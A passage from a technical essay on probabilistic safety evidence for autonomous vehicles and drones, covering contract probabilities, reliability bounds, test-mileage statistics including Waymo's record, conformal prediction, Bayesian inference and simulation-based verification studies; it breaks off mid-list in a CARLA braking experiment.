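A probability attached to a contract can have at least two meanings. Suppose a supplier sells a radar for use in fog, with the contract "if there is fog, the distance is accurate to 1 m". Fog occurs in 10 of 100 runs, and the radar is inaccurate in 5 of those 10.

The statement "if there is fog, the distance is accurate" is false only in the 5 runs with fog and a bad reading. In the 90 clear runs it is true automatically, whatever the radar does. The contract therefore holds in 95% of runs, although the radar works in fog only half the time. In general,

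P(if A then G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A))

If the manufacturer sells the same cars in a region where half of all runs are foggy, the 95% falls to 75%, even though the radar hasn't changed. The 50% stays the same if the fog is the same kind. A buyer who sees only the 95% cannot work out how the radar performs in fog without knowing how often fog occurred in the supplier's runs.

This distinction is unnecessary for deterministic guarantees, because *if A then G* is true in every run exactly when G is true in every run that satisfies A. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still uses the ordinary definition, under which a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G". The two meanings differ once engineers allow some runs to fail.

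In ScenicProver, Vin and colleagues keep the implication *if A then G*, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A contract's probability is the share of simulated runs, weighted by likelihood, in which this implication is true. One of the tool's rules for combining contracts instead uses the probability of the guarantee under each assumption, weighted by how often that assumption holds. If a detector is accurate in 99.9% of clear runs and 90% of foggy ones, and 10% of runs are foggy, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.989.

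Delahaye and Caillaud also use the implication, but in their theory the level depends on how the contract classifies fog. The radar meets its contract at level 0.95 if fog is a random input, but only at level 0.5 if fog is an open input, because the guarantee must then hold even if there is fog in every run. Clear runs can inflate the level only when the assumption concerns something the contract treats as random.

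Hampus and Nyberg's rule is stricter, because the level must hold for every permitted input history. Suppose foggy runs are split evenly between light fog, in which the radar is accurate 90% of the time, and thick fog, in which it is accurate 10% of the time. The average in fog is 50%, but under their definition the level guaranteed for the radar is only 10%. This figure is the safest for a carmaker that doesn't know where its cars will be used, but it is also the least informative about ordinary use.

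Bensalem and colleagues are less consistent. They describe a contract's probability as the chance that executions satisfying the assumption also satisfy the guarantee, but their formula uses the probability of the guarantee alone. For the fog radar, this third quantity could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the radar's accuracy in the 90 clear runs. A contract should therefore state which of these quantities its number is, and how often the assumption held in the data.

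The 2017 framework puts probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee, so it has a sharp threshold instead. If a braking controller's contract assumes that the distance error is below 1 m with probability at least 0.999, but the true probability is 0.998, the assumption is false and the contract places no requirements on the controller.

Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This is possible for the rear car. At 20 m/s, each 1 m/s² by which the front car's braking exceeds the limit adds at most 3.1 m to the gap the rear car needs, so the designers could promise that the shortfall will be no larger than that. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that doing the same for text or plans is much harder, because nobody has a suitable measure of how far one meaning is from another.

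### Parts that must all work

The union bound also gives a probability for a whole system. Suppose the rear car needs its camera, software and brakes to work, and each does so with probability 0.99. Each fails with probability 0.01, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.03, and all three work with probability at least 0.97. For three parts with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃,

P(all work) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

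This lower bound, also called the Fréchet bound, is the best possible from the three probabilities alone, because the probability that no part fails is exactly 0.97 if no two parts ever fail in the same run. It is 0.9703 if failures are independent and 0.99 if all three parts always fail together.

The bound weakens as the number of parts grows. For 30 parts at 0.99 each, it guarantees only 0.70, and for 100 parts it guarantees nothing. If failures were independent, the probabilities would be 0.74 and 0.37. Designers of large systems therefore need very reliable parts or more information about how failures are related.

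They can use that information in the chain rule. By definition, the probability that the software works given that the camera works is the probability that both work, divided by the probability that the camera works. Multiplying out and repeating the step for the brakes gives

P(all work) = P(camera) × P(software given camera) × P(brakes given camera and software)

With values of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.998, the product is 0.983. The rule is exact and does not assume independence, but the engineers must estimate the second and third factors from runs in which the earlier parts worked. If they test the brakes separately on a dry track, they measure the brakes' overall reliability on that track, which may differ from the brakes' reliability in runs where the earlier parts worked.

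Bensalem and colleagues recommend the chain rule for their three-layer architecture and give the Fréchet bound as a fallback. They also offer an intermediate formula, which adds to the Fréchet bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. They mistakenly present this formula as a lower bound on safety. It is an upper bound, because it doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. If each layer works with probability 0.99 and all three always fail together, the formula gives 1.00, while the true probability of safety is 0.99.

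### Parts that back each other up

When a system needs all its parts to work, positive correlation between their failures makes system failure less likely, because the failures fall in fewer runs. The same correlation makes failure more likely when the parts are backups and the system fails only if they all do, as when a camera and radar miss the same car.

Even weak correlation has a large effect. If each of two parts fails with probability *q* and the correlation between the failures is *r*, both fail with probability *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). For *q* = 0.001, the numbers per million runs are:

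| Correlation | Both parts fail | At least one part fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,999 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1,989 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1,899 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If two parts each fail with probability 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, which most engineers would regard as negligible, makes a double failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. The same correlation lowers by only about half a per cent the chance that at least one part fails. Designers who rely on a backup therefore need direct evidence that the failures are independent.

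Bensalem and colleagues write that if one language model underlies several layers, correlated failures make a calculation based on independence pessimistic but still valid. This is correct for their definition of safety, which requires all three layers to work. But in a design where one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes, such as a braking monitor that overrides a bad plan, assuming independence underestimates the risk.

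### Have complex systems outgrown deterministic methods?

Some engineers conclude from these difficulties that safety cases should rely on statistics throughout. In a 2021 gap analysis of cyber-physical engineering, Ledinot lists three claims that people usually combine to support this view:

- No system has zero risk.
- Future systems will be too complex for deterministic approaches.
- Formal methods do not scale, or cost too much.

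Ledinot replies that valid probability calculations would be as hard as extending formal methods to such systems. Ledinot argues that probabilities look easier because certifiers accept very simple models behind them, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. A standard fault tree cannot represent time, order or feedback, but in the rear car, braking changes the gap, which changes the next braking command. If the tree omits a combination of failures, the calculated risk is too low.

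A sound calculation would have to start with a model in which the system follows its equations of motion between random jumps, such as component failures. The engineers would then have to justify each simplification used to make the model small enough to solve. Ledinot also doubts that certifiers examine assumptions about independence and the tails of distributions as closely as their importance requires, and suggests that statistical approaches would be much less appealing if certifiers did.

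The first of the three claims is true but favours neither side, since a deterministic proof leaves the risk that its assumptions are false. The second is partly right. Ledinot's own drone has 35 failure modes, 30 recovery actions, 7 flight phases and 8 commands, which give up to 58,800 combinations before wind and ice are included. A medium-sized aircraft has about 6,500 failure modes. But a probabilistic model of the same drone has to cover the same combinations, so complexity is an argument against large models of either kind.

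Ledinot's claim of equal difficulty is convincing for probabilities that engineers calculate from models, but it does not extend to those they measure directly by testing. Engineers who run a complete system many times and count failures do not need a model of its inner workings, and the number of runs they need depends on how small a risk they want to show, not on the number of states.

The third claim is about effort, and neither side offers a systematic comparison. After four years of part-time work on the drone, Ledinot reports that even this tiny system needs a surprising amount of effort, which supports the critics. More recently, Vin and colleagues found that proofs for a drone took only a few minutes with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, while proofs of similar complexity for a car had taken significant time by hand. A computer checked the proofs, so the engineers did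 not have to trust the AI that wrote them. This makes writing proofs much faster, but engineers still have to build a faithful model and find out whether its assumptions hold.

Bensalem and colleagues prefer deterministic guarantees where these are achievable, but argue that a probabilistic guarantee is the right target for a whole system that includes a language model. One of their reasons is that random variation in the model's output makes a deterministic guarantee "ill-defined". This goes too far, because designers can allow for any output, as they do when a braking monitor can override any planner. Their other reason, that sensors and surroundings are unpredictable, is stronger, because no proof about the monitor can show how often it will receive a wrong distance.

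Hampus and Nyberg list several sources of probability, including random hardware failures, communication delays, false detections, human behaviour and rounding errors. These need different treatments. Engineers can usually calculate a strict limit on rounding error, so they need no probability for it. They can measure the rates of hardware failures and false detections. Human behaviour is the most difficult because drivers may respond to the system itself, for instance by cutting into the gaps a cautious car leaves.

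Ledinot proposes using both methods on the same detailed models. Engineers would first prove that the system keeps control as long as disturbances stay within set limits, and then show that larger disturbances are rare enough to accept. They would calculate the probability that the system stays within the region covered by the proof and count everything else as a failure, rather than list every route to an accident. If 99.99% of journeys stay within that region, the risk of an accident is at most 1 in 10,000 journeys, even if some causes of accidents are unknown.

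This overestimates the risk, which is the safer direction for an error, and avoids the fault tree's problem with missing combinations. But engineers still need a trustworthy value for the 99.99%, and an unforeseen disturbance could make that value wrong. Ledinot also notes that the system must detect when it is leaving the region, because a fallback such as emergency braking will not start if the monitor misses the departure. Ledinot calls the proposal speculative and leaves open whether it would be practical for large systems.

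## Statistical evidence from tests and from systems in operation

Engineers can estimate the figure that Ledinot's proposal depends on by running the system many times and counting failures. They need enough trials, and the trials must resemble the system's actual use.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose the rear car has a probability *p* of colliding on each test run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes *n* runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a car with a collision rate of *p* or more would rarely have passed. Statisticians then claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

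*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To support a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 runs, the designers need 2,995 runs without a collision, or about 3,000. A car whose true collision rate is 1 in 1,000 would pass this test 5% of the time.

The designers must also decide the number of runs in advance. A team that restarts the test after every collision, without changing the car, will eventually pass however bad the car is.

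### An exact bound when some trials fail

If the car does collide during the test, the designers can use the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer failures is exactly 5%. At any higher failure rate, that probability is lower.

For example, suppose the rear car collides in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs. With collision rate *p*, the chance of two collisions or fewer is

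(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁸

This equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.0063. The designers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the car collides in at most 0.63% of runs, about three times the 0.2% they observed. When *p* is small, the number of trials needed rises from about 3/*p* with no failures to 4.7/*p* with one and 6.3/*p* with two.

### One failure in a billion hours

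Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) of failure-free operation to support that rate. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take about 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that engineers could not avoid billions of hours of testing by using several independently written programs. If two programs each fail in 1 hour in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But engineers would still need billions of hours of tests to confirm that the programs fail together so rarely.

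Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, and judged that it could not make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

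These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. For a higher target rate, such as one failure in 10,000 hours, engineers need 30,000 failure-free hours, which 30 machines can complete in six weeks.

### Road deaths and test miles

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, starts from the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph (40 km/h) around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

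That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' fatality rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support a claim about the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling such cars.

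The required distance also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman uses a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for which the required distance is about 300 million miles. He adds that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road. If the fair comparison were half the average fatal crash rate, the required distance would double.

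### Waymo's record

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost as far as the 2016 minimum. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In its analysis, the fleet had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about 183 such crashes, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers.

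Waymo counts its own cars' crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways. Because many drivers do not report crashes, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so the adjustment does not explain most of the difference. Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

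An independent study supports the direction of the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviewed reports on 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. In both cases, the rear vehicle is the one that must avoid the crash.

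*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a comparison by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The comparison covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the results range from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

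Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, on the grounds that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them among crashes with "serious injury or worse", of which its percentages imply about 3, compared with an expected 58. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data for July 2021 to December 2024, but there have been at least two since then:

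- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them. The struck car then bumped an empty Waymo, according to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*.
- In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes.

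A third person died in August 2026, after the analysis period and outside the five cities studied. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV threw a pedestrian into the lane of a Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, but the exact upper bound is 2.3, about twice the US death rate of 1.09. Waymo's mileage is therefore not yet enough to show that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If there were no more fatal crashes, the bound would fall below 1.09 at about 578 million miles. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month between December 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total in another year and a half. The comparison is rough, because the US figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways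 and motorcycles.

An analyst could reasonably count only the fatal crashes that Waymo's software helped to cause, leaving out those in which a Waymo car was hit while waiting at a red light. The analyst must then leave out such crashes from the count for human drivers too, since they are also hit while waiting at red lights.

Such small counts can also make Waymo look worse than it is. Miller criticises a report by Hunter College and Open Plans, which found that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The San Francisco crash makes up a third of the report's evidence, which implies that the finding is based on only three crashes. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 because of random variation alone.

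### Software updates and new cities

The main assumption behind mileage arguments is that neither the system nor its use changes, according to Strigini, whom Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post. Between 16 and 29 June 2026, however, Waymo updated the software in every car capable of driverless operation after trouble in construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Nearly all of the 271.3 million miles were therefore driven with earlier software. The federal report on the motorcyclist's death, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists version 10 of the driving system, while a report filed in July 2026, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists version 11.

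A strict analyst would restart the count with each release. At 17 million miles a month, a release in use for three months would cover about 51 million miles. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so an 82% reduction would be easy to detect. If no fatal crashes occurred over the same distance, the analyst could conclude only that the fatal crash rate was below 5.9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the US death rate.

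Waymo instead pools all its releases and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's past effect on safety, but applying the result to the current software requires assuming that new releases are at least as safe as the old ones. Waymo evaluates each release before deployment, but an update can fail to fix even a known problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

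A large total can also hide a problem in a new area. If a new city accounted for 1% of the miles and had ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles. Separate figures for each city would reveal the problem, but only after enough driving in the new one.

Statistical evidence is particularly weak at the edge of the operational design domain. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Two other vehicles collided as one tried to pass it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Miles on surface streets provide little evidence about how often such events would happen if the fleet operated near more freeways.

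### Conformal prediction

The safety proof for the rear car relies on distance readings accurate to 1 m. Conformal prediction lets engineers attach a probability to such a margin without analysing the network or assuming that its errors follow a normal distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). In a common version, the engineers would proceed as follows:

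1. They train the distance network, then make 999 further journeys that they did not use for training. From each journey they take one reading at random and measure the true distance with a better instrument.
2. They calculate the size of the error in each reading and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. To cover 99% of future readings, they take the 990th error. In general, for *n* errors and a permitted miss rate α, they take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
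4. If the 990th error is 1 m, they report every new distance as the network's reading plus or minus 1 m.

The method requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The error in a new reading is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The margin covers the new error if it is among the smallest 990, which has a probability of 99%. This guarantee holds even if the network is very inaccurate, but the margin may then be 30 m instead of 1 m.

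Very low miss rates require a lot of data. To cover all but one reading in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration readings, because with fewer, the required position would be past the end of the list.

A thousand frames from one foggy journey are also a problem, because they resemble one another much more than they resemble a frame from the next journey, so they are not exchangeable with it. Engineers can avoid this by taking one reading per journey. If they instead record the largest error in each journey, there is a 99% probability that the margin covers every reading in a new journey of the same kind.

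The 99% coverage is also an average over all conditions. If 1% of readings come from fog, the guarantee can hold even if the margin is wrong in every one of them, and a rear car that enters fog would then have no protection.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability and can make even the average failure rate wrong. Suppose the 1 m margin fails for 0.5% of clear readings and 50% of foggy ones. If 1% of readings are foggy, the margin fails for about 1% of all readings. If the manufacturer sells the car in a region where 20% of readings are foggy, the failure rate rises to about 10% with the same network and margin. Li and colleagues warn that confidence from conformal monitoring cannot be trusted after such a shift.

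*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct for some shifts by giving calibration readings different weights. Here, each foggy reading would count 20 times as much as before. The engineers must know how much more common fog has become, and the errors in fog must follow the same pattern as before, so the correction does not cover thicker fog. With only about ten foggy readings among 999, the new margin would also be based on very little data. A controller that allows for the margin can also cause a shift, because it keeps longer gaps and so puts other cars at distances from the camera that were rare in the calibration journeys.

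### A probability inside a probability

Many guarantees from data contain two probabilities. For a whole car, they have the form

Pr over data [ Pr over runs (safe) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns future runs of the car, and the outer one concerns the data the engineers collect. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means that for at least 95% of the data sets the engineers could have collected, the method produces a car that is safe in at least 99% of its runs. If many teams followed the method with their own data, at most about 5% of them would get a car that is safe in fewer than 99% of its runs, and those teams could not tell this from their data.

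The exact binomial bound has the same structure, except that the data determine α. For the car with 2 collisions in 1,000 runs, α is 0.0063 and δ is 0.05. In conformal prediction, the basic 99% guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next reading. If the errors are independent and vary continuously, engineers can treat the two separately. With 999 calibration readings, the margin then covers at least 98.4% of future readings with 95% confidence.

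Reducing δ takes far fewer additional runs than reducing α by the same factor. The number of failure-free runs required is about ln(1/δ)/α, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 77% more runs, but reducing α tenfold takes ten times as many. A high confidence level is therefore little indication of how safe a car is. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.9% confidence when its tests show only that the car is safe in at least 90% of its runs.

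Peper and colleagues use both frequentist and Bayesian versions of the nested form. In the original environment, the outer probability is a confidence over the data. In a new environment, they update a prior belief with new runs, because an ordinary hypothesis test would only detect a significant difference between the two environments. The resulting outer probability is a degree of belief about one particular system, and it depends on the choice of prior. Many people mistakenly interpret the frequentist confidence as this kind of belief.

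### Letting a proof reduce the testing

A Bayesian calculation can also include what engineers knew before testing, such as a proof that the braking rule is safe. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

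Zhao, Salako and colleagues, including Strigini, applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Suppose that, before any road testing, the engineers believe with probability θ that the fatality rate is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most a higher target *p*. The least favourable prior puts the good possibility exactly at ε and the bad one just above *p*, since these are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the target is then at least about

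θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

If the target is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that rate, the engineers need the following distances to reach a probability of 95%.

| Belief before testing (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

With a prior belief of 90%, the engineers need only a quarter of the 275 million miles that the 3/*p* rule requires. With 50% they need almost the full distance, and with 10% they need more.

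Engineers need more than a proof to justify the 90%. For the rear car, they must also judge how likely it is that the front car's braking, the distance readings and the delay stay within their limits almost all the time, and that no other kind of crash is common. If they overestimate θ, the method is no longer conservative.

A single death can also undo the reduction in required testing. The engineers' belief that the rate is at most ε allows for a rate of zero, and the least favourable prior after a death puts all of θ at zero. The death rules out that rate, so the guaranteed probability of meeting the target falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a lower limit on the rate, on the grounds that no car is perfectly safe, but the engineers then have to defend that limit as well.

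## Simulation experiments that combine proofs, probabilities and tests

If a proof covers some of the situations a system will encounter, engineers can use their test runs on the others. This reduces testing more directly than using the proof to set a Bayesian prior. Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver for this purpose, posted it in November 2025 and later revised it.

### Proving some conditions and testing the others

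ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract:

- **Proofs.** Engineers write these in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They count as certain, but so far can cover only simple code without loops.
- **Tests.** The tool draws random scenes, simulates a fixed number of them and calculates an exact binomial bound from the failures.
- **Declared assumptions.** An engineer enters a probability and a confidence level, for example from a sensor maker's specification, and the tool accepts them without checking.

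The tool uses the union bound to combine components that must all work. It combines two contracts on the same component with a new operation called weak merge. For example, the rear car's designers may have proved that its distance reading is accurate in dry weather, but have no proof for rain. For each scene it draws, the tool counts a success without simulation if the weather is dry, and runs the simulation if it is raining. It then computes the binomial bound from all the scenes, including those it didn't simulate.

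The tool can save this time only if the starting scene determines which contract applies. If rain could begin halfway through a run, the tool would have to simulate the run to identify the contract.

### The braking study

In the emergency-braking study, the rear car starts from rest and must always stay more than 5 m from the car ahead. The proof covers scenes in which the front car is at least 1.8 m wide and there is no rain or snow, so the guarantees for the radar and the laser sensor both apply. In these scenes, which make up about 35% of the total, the combined distance reading is accurate to 0.1 m. Vin and colleagues also proved that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the brakes perform as specified in at least 99% of runs.

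After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee an accurate distance in 93.34% of runs outside the good conditions. Including the proved scenes raised this to 95.59% of all runs. Subtracting one percentage point for the assumption about the brakes gives 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor makers' guarantees, eight hours of testing gave 91.55%. More simulation could never raise either figure above 99%, because of the brake assumption.

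| Study | Completed simulations | Failures | Extra scenes covered by proof | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, all scenes simulated | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Braking, good conditions skipped | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, all scenes simulated | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, good conditions skipped | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole braking system, but their detailed output shows that these simulations checked only whether the distance reading stayed accurate to 0.1 m. An error of 0.2 m would rarely bring the cars too close, so a test that counted only breaches of the 5 m limit might have given a higher bound than either method did.

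The failure counts are another reason for doubt. Outside the good conditions, 5.4% of the completed runs failed. If the sensors always met their specifications in good conditions, those scenes would add no failures, and about 3.6% of runs should fail when the tool simulates every scene. Instead, 6.1% failed, or 220 runs rather than about 128, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken the specification that the proof relies on, or the two sets of simulations may have differed in some other way. At the expected failure rate, simulating every scene would have given a bound of about 94.4%, and the sensor guarantees would have added only about 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.

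### The drone study

The drone study is a cleaner comparison because its baseline tests the complete system. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer to either one when it is too far away. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite signals and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume that when reception is good and the wind is light enough, both estimates are accurate to 0.3 m and the drone follows its commands closely. Reception and wind meet these conditions in 53% of scenes.

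The drone never failed in any simulation, so the upper bound on its failure rate at a given confidence level depends only on the number of scenes. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9 divided by that number, which is 0.39% for 1,752 scenes and 0.19% for 3,718. Skipping the good conditions slightly more than doubled the number of scenes covered in eight hours, which roughly halved the bound.

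The AI tool that wrote the drone proofs in minutes could not substitute an easier theorem, because ScenicProver generates the theorems directly from the contracts. The AI could still prove that a contract holds when the contract does not express what the engineers meant.

### How much the premises matter

Vin and colleagues assume that their pieces of evidence are independent, so they multiply two confidence levels of 99.9% to get 99.8%. Even if the errors in the evidence were related, the combined confidence would still be at least 99.8%, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 0.2% by the union bound. The tool adds the components' failure probabilities, so it doesn't assume that components fail independently.

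The assumptions about the sensors and the drone's movement matter much more. If they failed in 1% of the drone scenes that the proof covers, the guaranteed probability would fall from 99.81% to 99.28%, which is below the result of testing everything. The combined method has an advantage only if these assumptions fail in fewer than about 0.4% of those scenes.

The results also depend on how often the scene generator produces good conditions. If these made up 10% of scenes instead of 35%, the braking bound would be about 93.0% for the same success rate in the tested conditions. A manufacturer would need weather and traffic data for each region to justify the mix of conditions.

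The simulated sensors are much simpler than real ones. Each adds an artificial error to the true distance. The "camera" processes no images and reports the true distance with a little random noise. The braking study therefore has no learned perception component, although it tests a way of combining evidence about learned components. Vin and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

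### From images to a probabilistic model

Other researchers have built their models from the output of real vision networks. In an influential early example, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates, which they estimated by running the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position and heading. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of these images, and the network classed 67.5% of those correctly, 30.4% as turned one way and 2.1% as turned the other.

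They used these frequencies as the probabilities in a Markov chain, along with simple rules for steering and movement. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees. Calculating 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network.

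Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects an image when the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on these the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. If the check rejects several images in a row, the system aborts. They found the probability of this to be very small, but they modelled each rejection as independent. Under that assumption, a rejection rate of 17.9% gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million for ten rejections in a row. The figure for a real taxiway is probably higher, because glare that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next nine.

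The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out of these calculations every type of error that never occurred in the data. For one heading, the network made no errors of a certain kind in 2,101 images, but by the 3/*p* rule such errors could still occur in up to 0.14% of cases.

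*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the same system without probabilities, making the worst-case assumption that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. This analysis doesn't need representative images, but it also doesn't account for how often the network is right.

The 2023 case study assumed that lighting and other conditions would stay as they were in the data. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed that a single table can be misleading. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Its accuracy on an equal mixture would be about 73%, a figure that would greatly overstate its accuracy for an aircraft taxiing at dusk.

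Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition and join them in sequence. For example, the aircraft might spend 20 steps in bright light and then 10 in the dark, starting the dark part from whatever position it has reached. The total probability of an error is the probability of an error in the bright part, plus the probability of completing that part without an error and then making one in the dark. When the order of conditions is unknown, they calculate an upper limit on the total probability that holds for any order. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply data for each, so the method doesn't account for unlisted conditions.

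### A calculated range compared with actual crashes

In March 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues tested whether such models give correct answers for a car. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car using the object detector YOLO11 approached a stationary red Toyota Prius. The car braked only while YOLO11 detected an obstacle, and the researchers counted a crash if the gap shrank to 5 m.

They built their model from images in three steps:

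1. They drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave about 181,000 images with known distances, and sorted these into distance bins.
2. For each bin, they calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate. By the union bound, if there are 20 bins and all the intervals must be right with 95% confidence, each one needs 99.75%.
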